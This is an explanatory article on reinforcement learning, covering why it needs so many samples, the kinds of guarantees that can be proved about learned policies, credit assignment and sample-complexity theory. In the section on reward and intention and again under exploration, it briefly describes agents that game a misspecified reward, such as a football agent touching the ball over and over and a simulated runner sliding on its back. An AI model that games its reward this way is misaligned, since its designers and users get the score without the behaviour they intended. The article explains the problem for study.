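# Sample inefficiency of reinforcement learning and the absence of guarantees on learned behaviour

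## What is reinforcement learning, and what could be guaranteed about a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves at a task by acting, observing what happens, and receiving a number, called the reward, that scores the result. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. Today this rule is usually a neural network. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. A common complaint is that training usually takes far more experience than a person would need to learn the same skill. Another is that the finished policy seldom comes with a proof of how it will behave. The two complaints are connected because most proofs about a policy require samples, a model of the environment, or both.

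Weighing either complaint takes some vocabulary, and one small example can carry most of it.

### A delivery robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a corridor of five tiles, numbered 0 to 4. Tile 0 is the top of a stairwell, tile 4 is the delivery desk, and the robot starts each delivery on tile 2. Its three commands are drive left, drive right and wait. Each drive command moves the robot one tile, but a faulty motor controller reverses the direction with probability 0.1. The wait command always leaves the robot where it is. A delivery ends when the robot reaches tile 0 or tile 4. Entering tile 4 earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

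This is a complete Markov decision process, the formal model behind most of the theory. The tiles are its states, the commands are its actions, and the 0.9 and 0.1 are its transition probabilities. One delivery from start to end is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, H. "Markov" means that the current state and action are assumed to contain everything that helps to predict the next state and reward. This assumption fails easily. For example, if the controller reversed more commands when hot, and the robot had no thermometer, the tile number and command would no longer be enough to predict the next tile. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor state design, environments that change over time and partial observability among the causes of such failures.

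The quantity to maximise is the return, the total reward of an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) is the return to expect, on average, from state s under a given policy. For the best possible policy the values satisfy Bellman's equation,

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ],

where R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. In words: the value of a tile is the value of the best command there, counting the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the robot lands.

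*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses a very similar grid world to show what the discount does. Suppose the motor is sound. With γ = 0.9, tiles 3, 2 and 1 have values 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so the values increase towards the desk. With γ = 0, only tile 3 has any value, and a robot on tile 2 has no reason to prefer one direction. With γ = 1, all three tiles have value 1, and on tile 2 driving left is worth as much as driving right, since the robot could always turn round later.

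With the fault restored and γ = 0.9, the values fall to about 0.98, 0.85 and 0.69. Driving right on every tile still earns the most reward, but it sometimes ends on the stairs. Starting from the middle, the chance of reaching tile 0 before tile 4 is q²/(1 + q²) = 1/82, where q = 0.1/0.9.

### Learning from scores

Anyone who knew the transition probabilities could solve the corridor problem by hand. Reinforcement learning applies when those probabilities are unknown and the robot can learn only from its own experience.

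That experience is less informative than the data in supervised learning, where each training example comes with the correct answer. For tile 2, a supervised label would be "right", but the reward is 0 whether the robot drives right or left. A reward gives information only about the action the robot took, not about the other actions it could have taken.

Two difficulties follow. One is exploration, the need to try actions whose consequences are still unknown. If a drop box worth 0.2 replaced the stairwell, a robot that found the box first and then always repeated the best command known so far might keep delivering there and rarely see the desk. A common remedy is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time. The other difficulty is credit assignment. A robot that wanders left twice before reaching the desk gets the same single reward of 1 at the end (before discounting) as one that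 goes directly, so the learner has to work out from many such episodes which commands helped.

Reinforcement learning methods differ in which data they can learn from. An on-policy method learns from actions that its current policy selected, so it needs new data after each change to the policy. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method that adjusts a policy in small steps, is on-policy. An off-policy method can also learn from data collected by older versions of the policy, or from a log of a human driving the robot. Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state, is the standard example.

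Reinforcement learning methods also differ in what they learn. A model-free method adjusts its values or its policy directly. A model-based method first estimates the transition probabilities and rewards, then computes a policy from the estimates. In the corridor, a learner that assumed the same fault on every tile could estimate the one-in-ten rate from a few hundred drive commands and compute a policy from it. But if the floor near the stairs were slippery, that assumption would be false and the plan would be wrong near the stairs, where errors matter most.

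### What counts as sample efficiency

Murphy describes value-based and policy-search methods as potentially "very sample inefficient", meaning that they may need many interactions with the environment before they find a good policy. Sample efficiency is how little interaction a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. One method may reach 80 per cent successful deliveries sooner than another but take longer to reach 98 per cent, so a comparison that leaves out the target means little. A comparison also needs to state the unit of interaction, since an episode may contain two decisions or two thousand.

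Sample efficiency concerns how many samples a learner needs, which is easy to confuse with how long they take to collect. Suppose a learner needs 10,000 deliveries and each takes two minutes. On the real floor, that is about two weeks of continuous driving. In a simulator that runs a thousand times faster, it is twenty minutes, but the learner still needs 10,000 deliveries, so the method is no more sample-efficient.

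Compute efficiency is a separate measure of how much calculation a method needs to reach the same level of performance. A model-based learner might need only 500 deliveries but run a long planning computation after each one. It would need fewer samples than the first learner but could easily use more electricity.

The number of samples matters most when a simulator cannot adequately replace the real world. Each sample then takes time and causes wear, and some do more serious damage. Even if the robot followed the best policy from the first day, it would fall down the stairs about 120 times in 10,000 real deliveries, and a learner does not start with the best policy.

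### Four promises

A "guarantee" in reinforcement learning may mean any of four things, and each requires different facts to be a definite claim.

| Promise | Property to state | Environments covered | Probability and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm converges | The limit that the values or the policy approach | All environments that meet the theorem's conditions | Typically certainty in the limit, with no deadline |
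| It finds a near-optimal policy within N samples | Average return within ε of the best possible | A class, such as all processes with a given number of states and actions and a given horizon | Confidence 1 − δ, over the luck of training |
| This policy fails with probability below p | A defined failure within one episode | One distribution of situations that supplies both the tests and later use | The bound p, and a separate confidence that the bound is right |
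| This policy never enters a forbidden state | No reachable state lies in the forbidden set | A set of starting states and a model of the dynamics | None: the claim covers every case the model allows |

Convergence is the weakest guarantee. Murphy notes that policy-gradient methods, which shift a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the estimated return, provably reach a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning may diverge once an approximation such as a neural network replaces its table of values. A local optimum is a policy that no small adjustment improves, but a much better policy may exist. A learner could also satisfy a convergence theorem without producing a useful policy in its first million episodes.

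A sample bound adds a limit on the number of episodes needed for learning. In the usual form, given by Steier (2026) in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum after N(ε, δ) episodes. Steier contrasts this with regret, the total reward lost to poor actions while learning, which suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable.

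δ limits the probability that a training run produces a policy worse than the bound allows. If a hundred robots are trained with δ = 0.05, on average at most five will be worse than the bound allows, but δ does not limit how often any of the others falls downstairs. ε limits how far a policy's average return can be below the optimum. "Always drive right" is optimal in the corridor, so it meets the bound even with ε = 0, although the robot falls once in 82 deliveries. With ε = 0.02 and no discounting, a policy that falls on 3.2 per cent of deliveries also meets the bound.

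The definition also does not limit what happens during the N episodes of learning. Steier motivates such guarantees with a clinical trial, where it would be unacceptable to give thousands of harmful treatments while an algorithm converges, but a bound on the final policy would not by itself protect those patients. The same survey describes two refinements that come closer to doing so. Uniform-PAC algorithms bound the number of episodes in which the policy falls short of a given level of accuracy, and the bound holds for every level at once. Policy certificates use the data so far to bound how far each episode's policy is from the best, so an operator can delay deployment until the bound is small enough. All these guarantees require the environment to belong to the class in the theorem. Steier warns that applying bounds for linear models to the features of an arbitrary deep network can produce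 misleading confidence.

A bound on failure probability applies to one finished policy rather than to the training algorithm, although both kinds of guarantee are often called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes using sampled trajectories to place PAC guarantees on whether a policy's outcomes violate safety constraints. Here "probably" refers to the chance that the test sample is unrepresentative, and "approximately" refers to the failures that the bound still permits. The bound does not measure optimality, so a mediocre policy can still have a very low bound on its failure probability.

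Such bounds can be accurate. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) certifies policies trained on many tasks and compares the certified bounds with safety rates estimated from ten million trajectories in each environment. The bounds held in every case and were close to the measured rates, especially for very safe policies, though they came from far fewer runs. The comparison confirms the statistics, but it cannot confirm that the test environments resemble the place where the policy will be used, and that resemblance is the weak point in the corridor example. A certificate that the robot falls on fewer than 2 per cent of deliveries would be correct today, but if the controller aged until it reversed two commands in ten, the same policy would fall on about 6 per cent of them.

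The claim that a policy never enters a forbidden state has no probability in it at all. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write it as

∀ s₀ ∈ X₀, ∀ t ≥ 0: sₜ ∉ S_unsafe.

The safety property requires that a system starting from any state in the set X₀ never enters the unsafe set. "Always drive right" violates this property because two reversals in a row take the robot from tile 2 to the stairs. A more cautious policy satisfies it by driving right on tiles 2 and 3 but stopping on tile 1 to wait for help. A robot following this policy never falls, but it completes about 89 per cent of its deliveries, compared with nearly 99 per cent under the reward-maximising policy. A robot that never leaves tile 2 also satisfies the property.

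A model of the environment replaces the probability. Marzari and colleagues treat the task as a question about the policy and environment together, which requires transition dynamics that the analyst knows or can approximate conservatively. They point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate over a long run. The proof for the cautious robot assumes that a reversed command moves it one tile and that waiting keeps it still, so the proof no longer applies if the robot can roll while it waits.

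### Reward and intention

A guarantee about reward is a guarantee about intended behaviour only if the reward captures the intention. In the corridor example, a robot that falls gets the same reward as one that parks and waits, because neither delivers its parcel. The building's owner would probably consider the fall worse. If each fall carried a penalty larger than the reward for about eight deliveries (without discounting), the cautious policy would become optimal.

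A convergence theorem or a sample bound would apply to either version of the reward, but would guarantee a different policy in each case. Neither result can show which version the designer meant. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is given extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Failure definitions and forbidden sets have the same limit, since people write those too. A proof that the robot stays off tile 0 doesn't cover a person standing on tile 3 unless someone included people in the model.

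## Why does learning from reward take so many trials?

A reward is a single number, and in many tasks only one arrives per episode, while a neural-network policy may have millions of parameters to adjust. Parameter updates based on that number are noisy even when the task has one step. Longer tasks require more trials to find any reward at all, to work out which action caused it, and to replace data that each change to the policy makes out of date. People also start a new task with knowledge that an untrained network lacks, although researchers disagree about how much this explains why people need fewer trials.

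### Noise in the gradient

Policy-gradient methods move a policy's parameters, θ, in the direction that raises the average return J(θ). That average runs over every possible episode τ, weighted by its probability:

J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) G(τ)

The learner can't differentiate this directly, because the probability of an episode depends on transition probabilities that it doesn't know. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this kind, uses the identity ∇P = P ∇log P. The logarithm turns the probability of an episode into a sum, with one term for each action and one for each transition. The transition terms do not contain θ, so they vanish, leaving

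∇J(θ) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. In practice, the learner runs an episode, works out the parameter change that would make each of its actions more likely, and multiplies the total by the return. The result points uphill on average, but a single episode can point almost anywhere.

A one-step task shows how noisy this is. Suppose that one action is correct and earns 1, that all others earn 0, and that the policy currently picks the correct one with probability p. A network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. For the correct action's logit, the REINFORCE estimate is 1 − p after a success and 0 after a failure. So

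mean = p(1 − p), variance = p(1 − p)³, standard deviation ÷ mean = √((1 − p)/p).

Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, derive this mean and variance for the two-action case. The noise in one sample is as large as the signal at p = 0.5 and about ten times as large at p = 0.01. Averaging n samples divides the noise by √n, so at p = 0.01 it takes 99 samples to make the noise equal to the signal. Even then the estimate is poor, since about 37 per cent of batches of 99 contain no success and produce no update. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the signal takes 9,900 samples.

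The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return before multiplying. Murphy shows that this leaves the average gradient unchanged because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so a term that is the same for every action cancels out. The usual baseline is the value function V(s). Subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

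Subtracting a value baseline helps most when states differ in difficulty. If half of the episodes start in a state where almost anything succeeds, plain REINFORCE reinforces almost every action taken there, and subtracting the value removes that effect. The one-step task has only one state, so the baseline helps little. At p = 0.01, a perfect value baseline reduces the 99 samples to 97. Pan and colleagues point out that above p = 2/3 it makes the variance larger than using no baseline. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) derives the constant baseline that minimises variance, which in general differs from the value. But with 100 equally likely actions, its formula gives 0.01, which is the same as the value, and subtracting it removes only about 1 per cent of the total variance.

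The gain can be larger on real tasks. Pan and colleagues measured the gradients of three language models on mathematics problems and found that a learned value baseline cut the variance by about 30 per cent. Their own method also subtracts the estimated effect of the other actions in the episode. On a standard set of problems, the smallest model averaged 29.5 per cent correct after training with plain REINFORCE and 53.2 per cent with the new method. The largest model averaged 75.5 and 78.5 per cent. The method reduced the number of new samples needed but not the total, because the team first trained the network that supplies the estimates on about 8.2 million recorded attempts, ten times as many as the policy generated while learning.

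### Finding the first reward

REINFORCE scales its update by the return, so if every return is 0, the update is 0 too. Suppose a combination lock has 20 steps and two buttons. At each step one button advances the lock and the other ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the twentieth correct press. Random pressing opens the lock once in 2²⁰ attempts on average, or about a million, and every update before then is 0. Picking a random action a small fraction of the time, which worked for the drop box in the corridor, doesn't help because the agent has no good behaviour yet to vary.

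A learner that recognises each step, knows that the lock is deterministic, and remembers what it tried opens the lock by the 21st attempt. If it presses left at step 7 and the attempt ends, then right is correct at step 7. Each step can therefore cause at most one failure, which limits the learner to 20 failures. It learns from where each failed attempt ended, since the reward for all of them was 0.

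*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the same kind of lock to show that algorithms that do not adapt their exploration to earlier observations need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon. Suitable adaptive algorithms need only a polynomial number, although theoretical lower limits apply to them too.

All three of the learner's advantages matter. If the correct button failed one time in ten, a single failure would no longer show that a button was wrong, and even a learner that knew the first 19 presses would reach the last step in about 14 per cent of attempts.

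Learning from reward can take many more trials when the learner can't recognise the state it is in, as Yuan and Xie (2026) found in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*. They trained two small networks with Q-learning on a ten-step lock in which a wrong action sends the learner back to the start. The network that received the current step as its input settled on the right sequence within 30,000 steps. The other received only the list of its past actions and had not reached the goal after 800,000. There are only ten possible steps but a huge number of possible lists, so the second network rarely met the same input twice.

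Even 30,000 is a lot, given that the record-keeping learner would need at most 65 steps on that lock, counting the final successful run. A neural network trained in small increments doesn't rule out an action after one failure, so it needs more samples.

Intermediate rewards can make exploration harder if they favour the wrong actions. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests its algorithm on a "diabolical" lock with ten actions, 100 steps and misleading intermediate rewards, where random play earns the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Rewards can also mislead by accident. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) describes a simulated two-legged runner, rewarded for forward speed, that ended up moving along on its back. He guesses that the runner, exploring at random, first found that falling forward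 earned more than standing still, then that a backflip earned slightly more. From there, he suggests, sliding was easier to learn than getting up and running.

### Spreading one reward over many actions

After receiving a reward, the learner still has to work out which of its actions led to it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961.

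Suppose an episode has 300 decisions, each a choice between two equally likely actions with its own logit. The final reward is 1 if the policy gets one particular decision right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the other 299. With a baseline of 0.5, each episode moves every logit by 0.25, either up or down. The logit for the decision that matters always moves in the right direction, while the other 299 move at random. Their combined noise is √299, or about 17, times as large as the signal, so updates from 299 episodes must be averaged to make the two equal. That is three times as many episodes as in the one-step example, even though half of these episodes succeed.

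The data are enough to identify the decision that matters much sooner. A learner designed to assume that exactly one decision mattered could look for the one whose choice always matched the outcome. After 15 episodes, the chance that any of the other 299 decisions had also matched every time would be below 1 per cent. REINFORCE doesn't use that assumption, which would be false in most tasks.

Real episodes can be much longer than 300 decisions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, reports that a typical reasoning attempt runs from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), often with a single reward for the final answer. *EPIG-Tree* (Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi, 2026) explains that when every token gets the same credit, training discourages the correct steps of a failed attempt and reinforces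 the mistakes in a successful one. Training also makes a good action less likely if a random failure happens to follow it.

A value function can give credit earlier. In the corridor, a move from tile 2 to tile 1 lowers the value from about 0.85 to 0.69, so the learner can tell the move was bad before the delivery ends. But the learner has to estimate those values from the same late rewards. Pignatelli and colleagues note that in longer and more complex tasks each action affects a smaller part of the outcome, which makes accurate values harder to learn.

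Another remedy is to return to an intermediate point and try several continuations from there. If attempts that share their first 100 steps succeed after one choice at step 101 and fail after another, the difference is due to that choice or to chance, and repeating the continuations reduces the effect of chance. Khomich and colleagues branch where they expect an extra continuation to improve the gradient most. On the word game Wordle, their method won 85 per cent of games, against 79 per cent for a method that scored whole attempts. On single-answer mathematics, assigning credit to branches also helped, but the choice of branching points made no clear difference. The approach requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy with text or a simulator but much harder with a physical robot.

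### Data that goes out of date

The REINFORCE formula averages over episodes from the current policy, so on-policy methods use each batch of episodes for one update, or a few, then discard it and collect new data. Pan and colleagues generated 8,192 new attempts for each of their 100 updates.

Importance sampling exactly corrects for the difference between the old policy that generated the data and the new policy being evaluated. It weights each old episode by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The unknown transition probabilities cancel, so the weight is a product with one factor per action, and its variance can grow quickly with the number of actions. For example, if the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one chooses between them 60 to 40, the average squared weight over 100 decisions is 1.04¹⁰⁰, or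 about 50. At that point, 1,000 old episodes are about as useful as 20 new ones. Over 500 decisions, the average squared weight exceeds 300 million.

Proximal policy optimisation avoids the long product of ratios by accepting some bias. It uses the ratio for each action separately and limits its effect on the update. If the limit is 20 per cent, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20 per cent. This allows several updates from one batch, but the mix of states still comes from the old policy. A corridor robot that used to turn left on tile 2 would have many records from tile 1 and few from tile 3. After it learned to turn right, those records would still concentrate its training on tile 1, which it now seldom visits.

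Q-learning is off-policy, so it can reuse old data without importance-sampling ratios, but its value estimates tend to be too high. It trains each estimate partly towards its own estimate for the next state, and the old data does little to correct errors for actions that rarely appear in it. Taking the maximum over actions then tends to select the overestimates. Methods that replay stored experience have to control this error.

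Relying on learned estimates can hinder learning even with fresh data. When Pan and colleagues trained a policy directly on estimated advantages, it learned faster at first than their unbiased method, then slowed down while the unbiased method kept improving.

### What people already know

In both the lock and the 300-decision example, a correct assumption about the task saved more samples than a better estimator would have. People bring many such assumptions to a new task. Irpan compares model-free reinforcement learning to black-box optimisation because it works on almost anything but uses samples to learn facts that a programmer could have built in.

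Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much some of these assumptions help players. They built a platform game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then changed the game's appearance in several ways but kept its underlying structure and reward the same. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, told them nothing about the goal, and recorded how long they took to finish and how often they died.

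| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Meanings swapped (for example, a coin for an enemy) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Free space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
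| All object cues hidden | about 20 | 40 |

So many people gave up on the last version of the game that the researchers more than doubled the pay. Players who finished often said they had to memorise it.

These changes should not affect a learning algorithm that lacks such knowledge, and most of them did not. The full game was too hard for the algorithms available, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent with an added reward for curiosity on a smaller one. Hiding meanings, objects or usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the steps it needed, probably because its type of network is built to process similar-looking things in similar ways.

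The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but the experiment does not account for the whole gap between people and the agent. In an initial test on another simple game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million. With new textures, people needed 6,500, but the agent's figure was still about 600 times as high. Prior knowledge must also explain some of the remaining gap, since these players still knew about gravity and arrow keys. The researchers themselves struggled to finish a version with all object cues hidden, gravity reversed and the keys scrambled, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

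Prior knowledge can also mislead. In a game with a visible princess and hidden rewards elsewhere, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that acted at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Whether a comparison with people is fair depends on what counts as data. An essay on the forum LessWrong argues that most of the famous ratios compare a trained system with an untrained one. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, and with a brain that evolution has already shaped. The essay concedes that evolution cannot be the whole answer, because whatever it supplies has to fit into about 3 billion base pairs of DNA, or at most 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain.

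Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agreed in the comments that the driving comparison is unequal, but he disagreed that equal data would close the gap. He argued that no known general learning algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after 18 years of training on videos, books and virtual worlds. He pointed out that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. This counts against the idea that the sheer amount of sensory data explains human learning.

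The essay also suggests that the brain's size helps, since larger models need less data to reach the same accuracy. Another commenter relayed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's objection that, under a published scaling law for language models, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. Patel estimates that humans need thousands to millions of times less data than models do.

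Nobody has run the experiment that would settle this, which is to give a machine a childhood's worth of experience and then a teenager's driving lessons. The essay's author estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing model-based method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means continuous driving, it is roughly 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times a teenager's practice but a ninth of the teenager's life so far.

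## What does theory prove about the data needed and about convergence?

People and machines start a task with different knowledge, so their trial counts are hard to compare. Theorems about sample complexity avoid this problem because their assumptions fix what the learner knows at the start, and they count the samples it needs from there. The most precise theorems cover tabular problems, where the learner keeps a separate entry for every state and action. The number of samples needed is large even for these problems, and for neural networks there is often no useful bound.

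### PAC bounds and regret

The PAC guarantee introduced earlier suits a learner that trains first and is judged on its final policy. A learner that has to earn reward while it learns needs a different count. In *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Dann and Brunskill (2015) count the episodes in which the policy is more than ε below the best. Their guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

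number of episodes k with V\* − V(πₖ) > ε is at most N,

where πₖ is the policy in episode k and V(πₖ) is its expected return. Regret adds up the shortfalls instead:

Regret(K) = Σ [V\* − V(πₖ)], for k = 1 to K.

A regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes can mean that the learner lost 1 in each of 100 episodes and nothing in the others, or that it lost 0.01 in every episode. With ε = 0.1, the PAC count, which is the number of episodes with a loss above ε, is 100 in the first case and 0 in the second. But it ignores how far a loss exceeds ε, so an episode that loses 0.11 counts the same as one that loses 1.

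Neither measure limits when the bad episodes happen. A bound of N bad episodes allows one to come after a million good ones, so the policy in place when training stops may be bad. But if the run lasts 100N episodes and the bound holds, a policy picked at random from the whole run has at most a 1 per cent chance of being bad.

### What a table costs

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analysed a learner with a simulator that it can query at any state. The learner tries every action in every state the same number of times and records how often each next state follows. It then solves Bellman's equation as if those frequencies were the true probabilities. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to estimate every action's value to within ε grows as

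SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

multiplied by a constant and a logarithm. Polynomial bounds for PAC reinforcement learning go back to work by Fiechter in 1994, according to *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL as an Application* (2025). Azar and colleagues reduced the power of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound for this method from four to three.

In a problem with 10,000 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100. SA is 10⁵ and 1/(1 − γ)³ is 10⁶, so for an accuracy of ε = 1 their product gives 10¹¹ samples, or a million for each action in each state. A simulator producing 1,000 samples a second would need about three years. With δ = 0.05, the theorem's constant and logarithm raise the number of samples to about 10¹⁴.

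Much of this data requirement comes from the discount factor. A problem used for the lower bound in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) shows why. In each state, the learner receives a reward of 1 per step until it drops into a dead state that gives no reward. An ordinary action avoids the drop with probability 0.99. With γ = 0.99, always taking that action has a value of about 50, while always taking an action that survives with probability 0.9904 has a value of about 51. To gain that extra 1, the learner has to detect a difference of 0.0004 between two probabilities. It takes about 62,000 samples of an action before the noise in its measured survival rate falls to 0.0004. In general, the difference to detect shrinks as (1 − γ)². The number of samples grows as the inverse square of that difference, which would give 1/(1 − γ)⁴, but an event that almost always happens has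 low variance, which reduces the growth to 1/(1 − γ)³.

Accurate action values do not guarantee a good policy. If each estimate can be off by 1, the learner may choose an action that is 2 worse than the best one at every step. Over the hundred or so steps that matter when γ = 0.99, the loss could reach 200, more than the largest possible return. The 2013 journal version of the work by Azar and colleagues covers the policy too, but only for small ε (up to 0.1 in this example).

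Zurek and Chen prove that the same rate holds for the returned policy at every useful accuracy. They also prove a lower bound that matches the upper bound except for constant factors. In the example with δ = 0.05, those factors make the upper bound about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ samples and the lower bound about 1.8 × 10⁷. So we now know how the number of samples required grows with S, A, γ and ε, but the 10¹¹ above indicates only the scale and does not predict the actual number.

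Zurek and Chen report gaps in the 2013 proof that no learner can beat this rate. The proof relies on samples from one state-action pair giving no information about another, which is false in the problems it used. Their replacement proof covers learners that fix the number of samples for each state-action pair in advance. For learners that choose each query after seeing earlier results, they cite a separate lower bound with a slightly weaker logarithmic factor.

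A delivery robot has to reach a state before it can collect data there, and random actions may take exponentially long to get it there, as in the combination lock. Dann and Brunskill's algorithm addresses this by keeping every model of the environment that is consistent with the data so far and planning with the one that allows the highest return. The robot earns a high return if that model is right, and otherwise ends up in states it has little data on, where it collects the data that corrects the model.

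For episodes of H steps, their bound on the number of bad episodes grows as H²SAC/ε², where C is the largest number of states that can follow one action. With the same 10,000 states and 10 actions, 100 steps per episode, five possible next states and ε = 1, the bound is 5 × 10⁹ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their lower bound has the same form without the C, so no algorithm could do much better on the hardest problems of that size.

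A policy from one run may be far better than these bounds guarantee, and the bounds do not identify the states where it chooses badly.

### Too many states for a table

A camera with only 100 black-and-white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰ images, or about 10³⁰. A learner cannot sample them all, so it has to generalise from the states it has seen to those it has not, which is the purpose of function approximation.

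Generalising needs much less data in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning. To pick a hypothesis within ε of the best in a set F, a supervised learner needs about log|F|/ε² labelled examples, or about 700 for 1,000 hypotheses and ε = 0.1. In *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, their notes on a lecture by the theorist Sham Kakade, Chaudhry and Ren attribute this to the reuse of data, since every labelled example can be used to test every hypothesis.

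An episode of reinforcement learning tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions. If a learner picks at random among A actions for H steps, a given deterministic policy agrees with one episode in Aᴴ on average. Chaudhry and Ren therefore give the number of episodes needed as Aᴴ log|F|/ε². With two actions and 20 steps, the requirement rises from the 700 examples to about 700 million episodes. The formula no longer includes the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon H. No algorithm can avoid this growth without further assumptions, because the only reward might lie at the end of one of the Aᴴ possible paths.

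The natural assumption to try first is linearity. Suppose a designer supplies d features, which are numbers computed from a state and an action, such as the robot's distance from the desk after a move. Suppose too that the best achievable return from every state and action is exactly a weighted sum of those features:

Q\*(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(s, a).

The learner has only d unknown weights. In ordinary linear regression, the number of examples needed is proportional to d. Theorists hoped that the number needed in reinforcement learning would be polynomial in d and H.

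Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that planning can be intractable even when the optimal action-value function is linear in d known features. For any planner that always gets within about 0.07 of the best return, some such problem requires a number of queries exponential in d or in the horizon H, whichever is smaller. This holds even if the planner can query a simulator at any state.

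The construction uses the fact that at most d directions in d dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. Each action gets one of these nearly perpendicular directions as its features, and the direction of one secret action also serves as the weights θ. The weighted sum of an action's features is large when its direction lines up with θ and small when the two are nearly perpendicular, so the secret action is clearly the best and the others all look much alike.

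The actions are then arranged in a tree. The secret action gives a reward and ends the episode. Any other action leads one level down, where the same secret action is still the best but gives a smaller reward. A planner that chooses wrong actions all the way down gets a reward only at the bottom, with exponentially small probability. At the top, the secret action is better than the rest by at least a quarter of a unit. But a planner can find it only by trying the actions one at a time, which takes a number of queries exponential in d, or by estimating the tiny rewards at the bottom, which takes a number exponential in H.

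Regression fails here because it needs correct values of Q\* as labels, and the simulator returns only rewards and next states, which are uninformative almost everywhere. Given d correct labels at state-action pairs with linearly independent features, a planner could solve for the d weights exactly.

The size of d matters too. One setting of the construction has about 2,450 actions when d = 1,000, few enough for a planner to try them all, and about 15 billion when d = 3,000. The randomness of the last reward is also essential. Weisz and colleagues note that if rewards and transitions are both deterministic, a known algorithm chooses badly in at most d episodes.

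Polynomially many samples are enough if the number of actions is a small constant and the best value of each state is also linear in the features. But Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) showed in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the computation can still take exponential time. Their problem has three actions and randomness only in the rewards. Each state assigns true or false to the variables of a logical formula, and the actions change those assignments. A learner that hasn't satisfied the formula sees a reward with exponentially small probability, so in practice it can earn a high return only by satisfying the formula.

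The result assumes that no randomised algorithm can solve such formulas in less than exponential time, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. If this assumption is right, the samples can be enough to determine a good policy even when there is no fast method for computing it.

### Assumptions that bring the cost down

Stronger assumptions make learning polynomial again. One is that the features represent the action values of every policy, not just the best one. A planner can then evaluate its current policy by regression, improve it and repeat. Another is the linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. Kane and colleagues list many more, including block models, where a small hidden state produces each complicated observation. They also list general measures of complexity, such as Bellman rank, that cover several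 of these cases at once.

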